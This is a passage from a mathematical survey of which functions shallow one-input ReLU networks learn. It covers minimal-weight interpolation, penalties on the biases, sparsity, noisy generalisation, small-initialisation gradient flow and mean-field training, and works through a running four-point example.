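The proof treats each kink separately. Suppose the slope changes by c at the point t. Two types of neuron have their kink there: p(x − t)₊, which is active to the right, and q(t − x)₊, which is active to the left. They change the slope by p and q, so p + q = c. Together they add |p| + |q| to the total weight, which equals the larger of |p + q| and |p − q|. Far to the left, only the left-active neurons contribute, each with slope −q, and far to the right, only the right-active ones do, each with slope p. Summing p − q over all kinks therefore gives f′(−∞) + f′(+∞), so the total weight is at least the sum of all |c| and also at least |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|.

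The larger of these two bounds is attainable. At each kink, p − q can take any value between −|c| and |c| without raising the cost above |c|. If values in this range can add up to the required sum of end slopes, the cost is the total change of slope. Otherwise p − q must fall outside this range at some kink, and the cost equals the second bound. For smooth functions, integrals replace the sums.

The second term matters when the function is steep but hardly bends. The line 5x has no kinks, but a network needs two neurons to represent it, as 5(x)₊ − 5(−x)₊, with a penalty of 10. The function 5(x)₊ also passes through (0, 0) and (1, 5) and has a penalty of only 5, so the smallest weights do not always give a straight line through two points. Many later papers avoid this complication by adding an unpenalized linear term ux + v, also called a skip connection. The penalty is then just the total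 change of slope.

In the running example with the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3), the linear spline and the one-kink function 2(x − 1.5)₊ both have end slopes of 0 and 2. Both terms of the formula equal 2 for each function, so each has a penalty of 2. The natural cubic spline has a penalty of 2.4, its total change of slope. Minimizing the penalty therefore rules out the cubic spline but leaves the other two tied.

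Savarese and colleagues prove that the linear spline, with suitable slopes beyond the outermost points, is always among the fits that need the smallest weights. They also found different functions tied for the minimum when they trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden neurons on ten points, using the squared loss and weight decay with λ = 10⁻⁵. The lowest possible value of their measure of weight size was 4.35, and both networks reached it. Networks with two, three and four hidden layers also learned functions that minimise this measure on the same ten points, although the formula covers only one hidden layer.

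### All the functions that tie

*Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) describes every function that fits the data with the smallest weights when the network has an unpenalised linear term. At each data point except the outermost two, the linear spline bends upwards, bends downwards or goes straight on. If the spline bends in opposite directions at two neighbouring points, or doesn't bend at one of them, all of these fits are a straight line between the two points. They also follow the spline on the first and last segments and continue those segments outwards. The fits can differ only between neighbouring points where the spline bends the same way. If it bends upwards at both, the fit between them can be any convex function that stays below the spline's segment and above the extensions of the segments on either side.

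In the running example, the linear spline bends upwards at x = 1 and x = 2. Between those points, a fit with the smallest weights can follow any convex curve from (1, 0) to (2, 1) that stays in the triangle with corners (1, 0), (1.5, 0) and (2, 1). If the last data point were (3, 1) instead of (3, 3), the spline would bend upwards at x = 1 and downwards at x = 2. It would then be the only fit with the smallest weights, and it would predict 0.5 at x = 1.5.

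Debarre and colleagues prove that, in general, the minimiser is unique exactly when the linear spline through the data never bends the same way at two neighbouring points. Otherwise there are uncountably many minimisers. Their algorithm finds one with the fewest kinks in at most two passes through the data. It starts from the linear spline and merges neighbouring kinks of the same sign. Two kinks at x₁ and x₂ with slope changes c₁ and c₂ become one kink with change c₁ + c₂ at the weighted average (c₁x₁ + c₂x₂)/(c₁ + c₂). This changes the function only between x₁ and x₂ and preserves the sum of the absolute slope changes. For the four points, the merged kink is at (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5.

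Even the sparsest minimiser may not be unique. A run of three or more bends in the same direction leaves one free choice if the number of bends is odd and none if it is even. Debarre and colleagues extend these results to fits that need not pass through the data exactly, such as those produced by weight decay of a fixed strength. For a strictly convex loss such as the squared loss, all minimisers take the same values at the training inputs, so the same analysis applies with these values in place of the labels. Weight decay on a regression problem therefore doesn't break the tie between minimisers, however small λ is.

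### Penalising the biases breaks the tie

Boursier and Flammarion add the squared biases to the cost. A neuron with its kink at x has bᵢ = −wᵢx, so wᵢ² + bᵢ² = wᵢ²(1 + x²). The inequality for two numbers then gives a smallest possible size of |aᵢ||wᵢ|√(1 + x²). With a free linear term, the representation cost becomes

∫ √(1 + x²) |f″(x)| dx

The same change of slope now requires larger weights the farther it is from x = 0. The table shows the effect on five fits to the four points, including the two from the introduction that follow a parabola between two lines and dip below zero.

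| Fit | Cost with free biases | Cost with penalised biases |
|---|---|---|
| 2(x − 1.5)₊ | 2 | 3.61 |
| Parabola between two lines | 2 | 3.62 |
| Linear spline | 2 | 3.65 |
| Natural cubic spline | 2.4 | 4.43 |
| Dipping fit | 3 | 4.47 |

The penalty is 2√(1 + 1.5²) ≈ 3.61 for the one-kink function and √2 + √5 ≈ 3.65 for the linear spline. The one-kink function has the smaller penalty because √(1 + x²), which weights a slope change at x, is strictly convex. All fits that tie under free biases change the slope by 2 in total, at an average position of 1.5, so the penalty is smallest when the whole change happens at x = 1.5.

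The difference between the two penalties is small and depends on where the data lie. If all four inputs move 100 to the right, the weight √(1 + x²) is almost a straight line over the data. Both penalties are then about 203, and they differ by roughly 0.0000002, far too little to influence training much. With free biases, moving the data does not change the penalty.

Boursier and Flammarion prove that the minimiser is always unique. They also prove that it has the fewest kinks if no six consecutive points form a strictly convex or strictly concave stretch of the linear spline, meaning that the spline bends in the same direction at most three times in a row. Data from a function with a few straight pieces usually meet this condition, but closely spaced data from a parabola do not.

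Six points are enough to show that the minimiser can have more kinks than necessary. For the points (±0.5, 0), (±1.5, 1) and (±2.5, 2.1), the linear spline changes its slope by 0.1, 1, 1 and 0.1. The only fit with two kinks merges each outer kink of the spline with its larger neighbour. Its kinks are at about ±0.59, and its weighted sum of slope changes is 2.56. Merging the two large kinks instead puts a kink of size 2 at x = 0, where the weight is lowest, and leaves the small kinks at ±1.5. This fit has three kinks, but its weighted sum is only 2.36. For random data with 35 points in one convex stretch, Boursier and Flammarion report that the minimiser is rarely among the sparsest fits. It can have close to 34 kinks when 17 would be enough.

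Boursier and Flammarion trained networks of 200 hidden neurons with λ = 10⁻³ on a small data set that needs two kinks. The trained function had exactly two kinks when the penalty included the biases. When the penalty left them out, the neurons' kinks were scattered, and the function was almost smooth in one place and had an additional kink in another. The networks had no free linear term, but adding one led to similar results. When the initial weights are small, however, both penalties give sparse functions, which Boursier and Flammarion attribute to an implicit bias that also acts on the biases.

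### Penalties that guarantee the fewest kinks

Nakhleh and Nowak (2025), in *Global Minimizers of ℓᵖ-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, change the penalty instead. They minimise Σᵢ |aᵢwᵢ|ᵖ with an exponent p between 0 and 1, and again leave a linear term unpenalised. Raising slope changes to such a power makes the penalty smaller for one large change than for several small ones with the same total. In the running example, the one-kink function has a penalty of 2ᵖ, which is less than the linear spline's penalty of 2 for every p below 1.

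With one input variable, they prove that every minimiser also has the smallest total change of slope and at most N − 2 kinks for N data points. When p is below a threshold that depends on the data, the minimiser has the fewest kinks of any exact fit. If the data never bend the same way at more than two consecutive points, this holds for every p below 1.

The six-point example shows why the threshold is necessary. At p = 0.5, the penalty is 2.10 for the fit with two kinks and 2.05 for the fit with three, so minimizing it still adds a kink. At p = 0.4 the order reverses, with penalties of 2.08 and 2.12. Nakhleh and Nowak have no efficient way to compute the threshold. They prove a similar result for several inputs, where they count nonzero input weights and biases rather than kinks. In a test with one input, a network trained with p = 0.4 reached the sparsest fit. It became sparse much earlier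 in training than networks with ordinary weight decay or no penalty.

Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, study classification with labels +1 and −1, where a function only has to be at least 1 at the positive points and at most −1 at the negative ones. They assume at least three label changes along the line and a mild condition on where zero lies among the inputs. Under the standard penalty on weights and biases, the minimiser is then unique and has exactly one kink in each group of equal labels between two changes, which is the smallest possible number. The result needs no condition on long convex stretches, because the graph does not have to pass through the points inside a group.

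If the biases are free, several functions again tie for the smallest weights, as in regression. But Drabik and colleagues find that weak weight decay with the logistic loss, a standard loss for two classes, rules out many of these functions. In those that remain, all the kinks within a group lie between the same two neighbouring inputs.

### What small weights imply for new data

Hanin's description gives an error bound that holds for every function tied for the smallest weights. Suppose the labels are exact values of a function whose slope never exceeds L in absolute value. The slopes of the linear spline then don't exceed L in absolute value either. The same is true of every fit with the smallest weights, because its slopes always lie between those of neighbouring spline segments. With m equally spaced inputs on [0, 1], every point is within 1/m of a training input. The fit and the true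 function agree at that input, and each changes by at most L/m between it and the point, so the error is at most 2L/m. For L = 1 and m = 100, this is 0.02. If we know only L about the function, no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. For random inputs, the bound grows by a factor of order log m.

Noise removes this protection, since two very close inputs can have quite different labels. The slope between them is then huge, whatever the slope of the true function. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, study this case for random inputs on [0, 1], a penalty on weights and biases, and a free linear term. Steep slopes can make the fit rise far above the labels. For the points (0, 0), (0.1, 1), (1.1, 1) and (1.2, 0), the linear spline bends downwards at both middle points, so the fit with the smallest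 weights has a single kink where the two steep outer lines meet. This kink is at x = 0.6 and has a height of 6, although no label is above 1. If the outer gaps shrink from 0.1 to 0.01, the peak rises to about 51.

The damage depends on how one measures error. Joshi and colleagues use the average of |f(x) − y|ᵖ over new data. For 1 ≤ p < 2, with probability approaching 1 as the amount of data grows, this error stays within a constant factor of the true function's error. The factor is proportional to 1/(2 − p). For p ≥ 2, which includes the usual squared error (p = 2), the error grows without bound.

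A rough calculation explains why the change comes at p = 2. A spike of height 1/ε occurs when both outer gaps are about ε times the middle one, and the probability of this is of order ε². Such a spike contributes about ε⁻ᵖ to the error. The average of these contributions over all ε down to zero is finite only if p is less than 2. More data does not help, because all the gaps shrink together and their ratios vary as much as before.

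Joshi and colleagues prove that spacing the inputs evenly keeps the error within a constant factor for every p, because a spike can at most double the height the fit would have without it. But averaging over all possible random training sets makes the error infinite even for p = 1, because the two outermost points can be arbitrarily close together and the line through them continues to the edge of the interval.

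The linear spline has no such spikes, because its predictions between two adjacent training points lie between their labels. With probability approaching 1, its error stays within a constant factor of the true function's for every p, including p = 2. If the biases aren't penalized, the linear spline and the fit that Joshi and colleagues study both have the smallest weights that fit the data. Two functions with equally small weights can therefore have very different squared errors, and here the one with fewer kinks has the larger error.

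### Whether training finds the minimiser

None of these theorems shows that gradient descent reaches the functions they describe. Hanin calls it plausible that it would if weight decay fell to zero during training, but leaves the question open. Training can get stuck because the optimization problem is not convex in the weights, even though it is convex in the function.

Drabik and colleagues give an example with the points −2, −1, 1 and 2 and alternating labels. For networks with four hidden neurons and free biases, the lowest value of the objective is 6, but there are plateaus at 7 and 11, where no small change lowers the objective to first order. Adding a free linear term removes these plateaus and leaves the best functions unchanged. Every point that meets the first-order conditions for a minimum is then a global minimum, at any width that can fit the data.

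Their experiments agree with this. They trained networks with Adam, a widely used variant of SGD, on the logistic loss with weak weight decay and 60 random seeds per setting. Among the runs that classified all the training points correctly, those with a free linear term consistently came close to the global minimum. Without the term, the best runs also reached it, but the average run usually stayed well above it.

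Training without a penalty does not always find the function with the smallest weights. In the kernel regime, with suitable uniform initial weights, gradient descent on the four points ends close to the natural cubic spline, which requires weights of size 2.4 when 2 is possible. Very small initial weights are more promising. Gradient flow keeps aᵢ² − wᵢ² − bᵢ² constant, so if all the weights start near zero, aᵢ² stays close to wᵢ² + bᵢ². This is the balance that minimises each neuron's size when biases are included. However, it only makes the weights nearly as small as possible for each neuron's contribution, and a different function might still fit the data with smaller weights. Boursier and Flammarion cite examples from Chistikov, Englert and Lazić (2023) in which training tends towards the sparsest fit even though another fit has smaller weights.

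## Gradient flow from very small initial weights

Maennel and colleagues follow the training path of networks with one hidden layer. They multiply random starting weights by a scale λ, run gradient flow to the end, and ask what happens to the trained function as λ goes to zero. When λ is small, training has two phases. The neurons first turn towards a few directions that depend only on the data, while the loss barely changes. They then grow and fit the labels. The first phase can leave a very wide network with only a few distinct neurons, which explains why the trained function can be so simple and why training sometimes ends before the network fits the data.

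### Why neurons turn before they grow

Write v = (w, b) for a neuron's input weight and bias, and x̃ = (x, 1) for an input with an extra 1, so that wx + b = v · x̃. With the squared loss, gradient flow gives

da/dt = v · D and dv/dt = aD, where D = Σₖ (yₖ − f(xₖ)) x̃ₖ

and the sum runs over the training points at which the neuron is active. Suppose |a| equals the length of v at the start. Gradient flow preserves a² − |v|², so the two stay equal and a keeps its sign s. Splitting v into a length r and a direction u then gives

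d(log r)/dt = s (u · D)

du/dt = s [D − (u · D) u]

The length r appears on the right-hand side only through the network's output f, which is part of D. While all weights are of order λ, f is of order λ², so D is almost exactly the sum of yₖx̃ₖ over the active points. The direction therefore turns at a speed that does not depend on λ. The length, however, has to grow by a factor of about 1/λ before the neuron affects the output, which takes a time of about log(1/λ)/|D|. As a result, the neurons turn more completely before any of them affects the output when λ is smaller.

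### Sectors and extremal directions

During the first phase, D changes only when a neuron switches on or off at a training point. Maennel and colleagues therefore divide the possible vectors v into sectors, grouping together all v that give the same sign of v · x̃ₖ (positive, zero or negative) at every training point. With one input and K training points, the lines v · x̃ₖ = 0 cut the (w, b) plane into 2K wedges, and D is constant inside each wedge. A vector on one of these lines has its kink exactly at a training point, and the kink stays there if the gradient pushes the vector back towards the line from both sides.

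For the squared loss, the turning follows the function

G(u) = Σₖ yₖ (u · x̃ₖ)₊

which measures how well the output of a neuron with direction u matches the labels. Neurons with positive output weights move uphill on G, and neurons with negative output weights move downhill. An extremal direction is a strict local maximum or minimum of G among vectors of length 1. Apart from exceptional starting points, every neuron either approaches an extremal direction or reaches a sector where D is zero and stops moving.

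### Finitely many functions at any width

Suppose a network has one neuron for each direction in a chosen set of extremal directions, and gradient flow trains it from infinitely small weights. The function it learns depends only on the data and the chosen set. Theorem 1 of Maennel and colleagues states that a network of any width converges to one of these functions as λ goes to zero, except for a set of starting weights with probability zero. Because the number of sectors is finite, so is the number of possible functions. For K training points on a line, they find that the function has at most 2K + 1 kinks, however many neurons the network has.

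In their Theorem 2, Maennel and colleagues describe these functions as the result of growing a network one neuron at a time. Groups of neurons with different extremal directions grow at different rates |D|, so for small enough λ one group finishes fitting while the next is still negligible. They derive the turning phase in detail, but their argument for the remaining steps is incomplete, and they call it a "physicist's proof".

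The paper's main illustration is a network with about 200 hidden neurons, trained on five points with x = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and y = 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. With small initial weights, the trained function is usually the linear spline through these points. The paper then keeps the same random draw of initial weights and varies only its scale, λ. At λ = 0.8, the function between the points is an arbitrary-looking curve. It becomes simpler as λ falls through 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the pieces look straight at λ = 0.1 and below.

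This data set cannot show whether training favours few kinks or a small total change of slope, because the linear spline does well on both. It bends upwards at −1, downwards at 0 and upwards at 1, so no fit has fewer kinks, and with a free linear term every other fit has a larger total change of slope. Neurons with positive output weights gather at extremal directions that have kinks at −1 and 1 or are constant over the data, and those with negative output weights gather at extremal directions with kinks at −2 and 2. None of these directions has its kink at 0, so the spline's middle kink must form later, while the loss is falling. The first phase therefore limits the possible functions but does not fix the final positions of the kinks.

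In a second experiment, Maennel and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons on many points from a W-shaped function with five straight pieces, so that the data points outnumbered the kinks needed to fit them. The kinks gathered at the turning points of the W instead of at the training points, and the trained function had almost the smallest possible number of pieces.

### One neuron for the four points

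For the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3), only the last two have nonzero labels, so

G(w, b) = (2w + b)₊ + 3(3w + b)₊

A neuron that is active at both these points has D = 1·(2, 1) + 3·(3, 1) = (11, 4). This direction is the only local maximum of G. A neuron pointing in this direction is active at all four points, since 11x + 4 is positive for x above about −0.36. Every neuron with a positive output weight that starts active at x = 2 or x = 3 turns towards this direction. Neurons with negative output weights turn away from it until they are inactive at both points.

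The vector D = (11, 4) has length 11.7, so an aligned neuron takes about 1.2 units of time to grow by a factor of a million. The angle between a neuron and D shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.085 units. By the time the neurons are large enough to affect the network's predictions, the aligned ones point in nearly the same direction and act as a single neuron.

This neuron then grows until D = 0, which means that its line is a least-squares fit to the points at which it is active. The table gives the least-squares line for each set of active points that occurs as the kink moves to the right.

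| Active at x = | Least-squares line | Is the neuron active at exactly these points? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | x − 0.5 | No, the line is negative at x = 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.5x − 1.67 | No, the line is negative at x = 1 |
| 2, 3 | 2x − 3 | Yes, and it fits all four points |
| 3 | Any line through (3, 3) | Yes, if it crosses zero between 2 and 3 |

The neuron has no resting point until its kink has passed x = 1. After that, it can settle at 2(x − 1.5)₊, which fits the data exactly. The resting points in the last row fit poorly, because a neuron with its kink beyond x = 2 outputs zero at x = 2, where the label is 1, giving a loss of 0.5. In a numerical solution starting from the direction (11, 4), the kink moves steadily to the right, and the loss falls below 0.5 before the kink reaches x = 1. Gradient flow never increases the loss, so the kink cannot pass x = 2, and it ends at 1.5.

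The prediction at x = 1.5 is therefore 0. The linear spline, which Williams and colleagues find when kinks gather at training points, predicts 0.5, so the feature-learning regime does not give a single prediction for these data. The one-kink function also requires the smallest weights of all exact fits if the measure of size includes the biases but not a linear term. This calculation is only an illustration, because it ignores the small neurons left outside the main group. Some of these have a nonzero gradient once the predictions at x = 0 and x = 1 rise above zero, but they have little time to grow before the kink passes both points, and their effect should vanish as λ goes to zero.

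### Data for which a full proof exists

The neuron in this example turns from (11, 4) to the direction (2, −3) while it grows. Such simultaneous turning and growing is the main obstacle to a proof. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022), the first complete analysis for regression, avoids it by assuming that the extended inputs x̃ₖ are perpendicular to each other. A neuron that has aligned then keeps its direction as it grows.

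From small enough initial weights, gradient flow provably reaches zero loss and, as the initialization scale λ goes to zero, approaches a zero-loss network with the smallest possible sum of squared weights and biases. One group of neurons aligns with the sum of yₖx̃ₖ over the positive labels and fits all of them, and another group does the same for the negative labels. The group whose sum has the larger norm fits its labels first. Before the second group fits its labels, the parameters linger near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lower the loss.

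With one input, at most two points can satisfy the assumption. Boursier and colleagues trained 60 neurons on (−0.5, −1) and (2, 1). The sum for the positive label is twice as long as the one for the negative label, so theory predicts that the second group needs about twice as long to grow. In the experiment, the loss first dropped after about 5,000 steps and again after about 11,000. A straight line fits both points, but the trained function has two kinks. Solving for the two neurons gives

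f(x) = 0.4(x + 0.5)₊ − 0.4(2 − x)₊

This function matches the line 0.8x − 0.6 between the two points but has only half its slope outside them. It needs smaller weights, with a total size of 1.34 compared with 2 for the line. An experimenter who looked only between the training points would see the linear spline.

The theorem requires at least one neuron with a positive output weight that starts out active at every positively labelled point, and at least one with a negative output weight that starts out active at every negatively labelled point. When the inputs are perpendicular and the weights are random, each additional point with a given label halves the chance that a neuron meets the condition for that label. With 20 positively labelled points, only about one neuron in two million meets the positive condition, so the width has to grow exponentially with the amount of data. Boursier and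 colleagues expect narrower networks to reach zero loss too, but with more than two kinks.

Chistikov, Englert and Lazić, in *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network*, allow neurons to turn while they grow. In their setting, a single target neuron produces the labels, and every input makes an angle of less than 45 degrees with that neuron's weight vector. All active neurons with positive output weights first align with one direction. They then turn towards the target, and Chistikov and colleagues prove that they stay closely aligned with each other as they do. The loss goes to zero at any width, as long as at least one suitable neuron is active at the start. As λ goes to zero, every neuron that remains is a positive multiple of the target, so the trained function equals the target.

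The theorem does not cover the four-point example, even though one neuron fits its data too. That neuron is inactive at x = 0 and x = 1, so the angles there are larger than 90 degrees. The theorem also requires an extremely small initial scale λ, with an upper bound below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for ten training points. Chistikov and colleagues saw the same behaviour in experiments with much larger initial weights, ordinary step sizes and angles spread around 45 degrees, so the proof probably requires a much smaller λ than the behaviour itself does.

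Boursier and colleagues had suggested that training from tiny weights would also select the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights when the inputs are not perpendicular. Chistikov and colleagues disprove this with the examples mentioned earlier, in which training tends towards the sparsest fit even though another fit has a smaller sum of squared weights. In that other fit, the neurons point in two different directions instead of all lying along the target. Chistikov and colleagues also cite a proof by Vardi and Shamir (2021) that, even for a single ReLU neuron, no nontrivial penalty function exactly describes which fit training selects.

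### Training that stops before it fits

The alignment that removes unnecessary neurons can also remove necessary ones, as Maennel and colleagues noticed in the limit they study. Suppose all inputs lie between −1 and 1 and all labels are positive. Any two extended inputs then have a positive inner product, because xx′ + 1 > 0. In every sector with at least one active point, D is a sum of such inputs with positive factors, so D is active at all the points. There is therefore only one extremal direction, and the network ends up with no more flexibility than one neuron. That is enough for the four points of the running example, which also have a single extremal direction, but most data need more.

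Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, turned this observation into a theorem. They first prove that a version of the alignment phase occurs for a fixed positive λ, for both the squared loss and the logistic loss. The proof requires data in general position, output weights at least as large as the input weights, and a function G without saddle points. The last condition always holds with one input and a bias. If the initial weights are also scaled by 1/√n, where n is the number of neurons, the required λ does not depend on the width.

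They then consider three points with positive labels, the middle one much lower than the other two. Two neurons can fit these points, but below a certain λ, gradient flow converges to the least-squares line at every width, including the infinite-width limit. In their experiment, the inputs were −0.75, −0.5 and 0.125, with labels 1.1, 0.1 and 0.8. After two million steps, a network with 200,000 neurons had converged to the least-squares line, which predicts about 0.69, 0.67 and 0.64 at these inputs.

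The network stays there because it has no neurons left that could reduce the loss. The prediction at the leftmost point is 0.41 too low, so a neuron with a positive output weight that is active only there would reduce the loss, but all such neurons have joined the main group or switched off at every point. Neurons with negative output weights remain, but growing them would increase the loss. Earlier proofs that infinitely wide networks reach zero loss assume that every direction always has some neurons pointing in it. Networks with smooth activations preserve this property, but ReLU networks can lose it when the data set is finite.

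It is an open question how general this failure is. In the three-point example, it disappears if some output weights start smaller than the corresponding input weights, because these output weights can change sign early in training. Boursier and Flammarion also tried such an initialisation on 40 points from a function with eight neurons. The trained network still did not fit the data, and its function had only five distinct neurons. It missed two small bumps because no neurons were left in the narrow sectors that could produce them. The function seemed to be about the best fit possible with five neurons.

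Growing a network in stages would avoid these failures, because a new small neuron in the right sector can always reduce the training error if it is not yet zero. Maennel and colleagues argue that ordinary small weights lie somewhere between staged growth and their limit, since a few neurons usually remain in each sector after the first phase and can grow later. They tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, using an algorithm that repeatedly adds the neuron that lowers the loss most after a few steps. With many training images, the algorithm was nearly as accurate as ordinary training and used very few neurons compared with the number of images. With fewer images, ordinary training was clearly better. An average of several grown networks performed closer to ordinary training, which suggests that a wide network may behave partly like a collection of small ones.

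### When a poor fit gives better predictions

If the labels contain noise, failing to fit some of them can be an advantage. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) studies labels that are a linear function of d inputs plus noise. With N training points, the directions D differ from their averages over all possible data by at most about √(d log N / N). For large N, the noise therefore has little influence on the first phase, and only two extremal directions remain. When the inputs are evenly spread, these two directions are close to plus and minus the true slope vector.

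They prove that once N exceeds a constant times d³ log d, gradient flow from small weights converges at any width to

f(x) = (β₊ · x)₊ − (−β₋ · x)₊

Here β₊ and β₋ are the least-squares solutions on the halves of the data where the true function is positive and negative, respectively. If they were equal, f would be exactly linear. The network could fit every noisy label but does not, however long it trains. Its expected squared error exceeds the noise level by only about d/N. By contrast, the fully trained kernel networks of Lai and colleagues and the smallest-weight fits of Joshi and colleagues match noisy data exactly, and their error does not vanish as the data set grows.

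The proof assumes that no inputs lie near the plane where the true function is zero, which rules out ordinary Gaussian data. Boursier and Flammarion therefore tested Gaussian inputs with d = 5 on a network with 10,000 neurons and 60,000 parameters. Up to about 3,000 training points, the network fitted all the labels and predicted new data much worse than least squares. With more points, it stopped fitting the noise, and its error on new data fell almost to that of least squares. The share of neurons whose cosine similarity to the least-squares direction was above 0.9 in absolute value rose from 31 percent with 500 points to 91 percent with 5,000. Large step sizes can also prevent an exact fit, but the network still did not fit the labels exactly when the steps were very small.

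So a wide network that starts from small weights can end at an almost linear function because the data are plentiful rather than easy to fit. This seems to take a lot of data, at least for a linear target, since the threshold is 3,000 points for five inputs.

### Kinks that all start at zero

Training can also end near linear regression even when the initial weights are not tiny. Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020), in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent*, study a widely used initialisation in which the input weights have a fixed size, the output weights are of order 1/√n and the biases are zero. With one input variable, every kink starts at x = 0, so the network is initially linear on each side of zero. It can become more flexible only if some kinks move past training points.

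They prove that this often does not happen. The result requires that no training input is zero and that the best regression lines for the positive and the negative inputs both pass through the origin. With a small enough step size, the probability that no kink ever crosses a training point approaches 1 as the width grows. As in the cubic-spline results, gradient descent changes the network's function almost entirely through the output weights. Here they can only adjust the slopes on the two sides of zero, because there are no kinks near the data to produce a curve.

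The simplest example has six points, with inputs −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and labels −1, 2, −1, 1, −2, 1. The best line on each side of the origin is zero everywhere, so the network learns almost nothing. Its loss, half the mean squared error, stays at 1 or above, although six neurons are enough to fit the points exactly. In a larger test with 300 points and 16 neurons, the kinks stayed between −0.2 and 0.2, while all the inputs were below −0.5 or above 0.5.

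Adding neurons makes this failure more likely. Holzmüller and Steinwart suggest two remedies, spreading the initial kinks at random and letting the first layer learn faster. Neither addresses the failures caused by early alignment, in which the kinks start spread over the data and training brings them together.

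## Mean-field limits and training with noise

The proofs for very small initial weights follow individual neurons. In a network with thousands of neurons, it can be easier to follow their distribution, much as physicists describe a gas by its density. This description is called the mean-field limit. If training includes random noise and a penalty on the weights, the mean-field limit leads to a bound on the number of kinks in the trained function that holds for almost any initial weights. Without these additions, the limit does not by itself determine how many kinks there are.

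### A network as a distribution of neurons

Put a factor 1/n in front of the sum over neurons:

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ (wᵢx + bᵢ)₊

Each neuron is a point (a, w, b) in three-dimensional space, and the output is the average of a(wx + b)₊ over these points. As n grows, the average becomes an integral over a probability distribution ρ (rho):

f(x) = ∫ a(wx + b)₊ ρ(a, w, b) da dw db

Because of the factor 1/n, the derivative of the output with respect to each parameter is of order 1/n, so theorists multiply the step size by n to compensate. Each neuron then moves a distance that does not shrink as the width grows, unlike in the kernel regime.

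With the mean squared error over M training points, every neuron moves downhill on the function

Ψ(a, w, b) = Σⱼ eⱼ a(wxⱼ + b)₊, where eⱼ = (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)/M

Neurons influence each other only through the errors eⱼ, so neurons with the same parameters move together, and the whole distribution flows through parameter space.

Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that SGD follows this flow as the width goes to infinity and the step size to zero. The approximation is good once the width is much larger than the number of parameters per neuron. In one test, a network with 800 neurons learned to distinguish two 40-dimensional normal distributions with the same mean and different spreads, and the distribution of the neurons' weight-vector lengths closely matched the predicted density throughout training. The theorem requires a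 smooth, bounded activation, which excludes ReLU. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (2019) adds a guarantee for noisy SGD with unbounded activations, but that guarantee depends on the dimension of the data.

Because the output is linear in ρ, the squared loss is a convex function of ρ. This does not guarantee that training reaches the lowest possible loss, because neurons can only move continuously. As Mei and colleagues point out, if the distribution consists of two separate clumps, the share of neurons in each cannot change while they remain apart, even if a different split would lower the loss. The flow, called a Wasserstein gradient flow, is steepest descent under this constraint, with the distance between two distributions measured by how far the neurons have to travel.

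Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, proved that under conditions on the activation and the initial distribution, if this flow converges, its limit is a global minimiser. They did not prove that the flow converges. Boursier and Flammarion's three-point example shows that even infinitely wide ReLU networks do not always reach a global minimum.

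Neither convergence result limits the number of kinks. Without a penalty, every exact fit is a global minimiser, including the one-kink function, the linear spline and the natural cubic spline in the running example. Chizat and Bach's result also covers training with a penalty on the size of the neurons, where the limit is a function with the smallest weights. The number of kinks then again depends on what the penalty includes.

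### How data points attract kinks

Williams and colleagues use the mean-field description to study where kinks move. They replace each neuron's three parameters with a signed magnitude, a√(w² + b²), and the angle of the vector (w, b). The angle alone determines where the kink is and on which side of it the neuron is active.

The velocity of a neuron's angle depends on the errors at the training points where the neuron is active. When the neuron's kink crosses a training point, that point joins or leaves this set, so the velocity jumps. If the jump reverses the direction of motion, kinks on either side of the point all move towards it or all move away from it.

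Suppose the two rightmost training points are at x = 0 and x = 1, and the prediction is too high by 1 at x = 0 and too low by 0.5 at x = 1. Take a neuron with a positive output weight that is active to the right of its kink. While the kink is just to the right of 0, the neuron is active only at x = 1, where more output would reduce the loss, so the kink moves left. Once the kink passes 0, the neuron is also active at x = 0, where the larger error pushes the kink back to the right, so it stays at 0. If the prediction at x = 0 were too high by only 0.3, the kink would keep moving left.

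More generally, Williams and colleagues find that neurons gather at points where the error is large and has the opposite sign to a weighted average of the neighbouring errors. Neurons with positive output weights gather where the prediction is too high, and those with negative output weights gather where it is too low.

This rule describes a single moment in training. The errors keep changing, and Williams and colleagues do not prove where the kinks are when training ends. In the running example with very small initial weights, the kink passes both x = 0 and x = 1 and stops at 1.5. All the neurons that matter share this kink, so when it reaches one of these points, the prediction there is 0, which matches the label, and no error holds the kink in place.

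Gradient flow keeps a² − w² − b² constant for each neuron, and how freely the neuron's kink can respond depends on this quantity. Williams and colleagues compare training in the original parameters with a simpler flow in magnitude and angle. Training in the original parameters multiplies the speed of the magnitude by a² + w² + b² and the speed of the sideways motion by a². The ratio a²/(a² + w² + b²) therefore measures how much a neuron can turn for a given growth in magnitude. For a neuron of magnitude 1, the ratio is about 0.0001 if the conserved quantity is −100, 0.5 if it is 0, and about 0.9999 if it is 100. At −100 the kink is practically fixed, which gives the kernel regime and, with suitable initial weights, cubic splines. In an experiment on samples from a sine curve, the trained function changed from smooth to piecewise linear as the conserved quantity increased, and clusters of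 kinks appeared at the samples.

### Noise that removes the influence of the start

Shevchenko, Kungurtsev and Mondelli (2021), in *Mean-field Analysis of Piecewise Linear Solutions for Wide ReLU Networks*, study training with noise and weight decay. Every step uses one randomly chosen training point and updates each neuron θᵢ = (aᵢ, wᵢ, bᵢ) by

θᵢ ← (1 − 2λs)θᵢ + 2s(y − f(x)) ∇[aᵢ(wᵢx + bᵢ)₊] + √(2s/β) gᵢ

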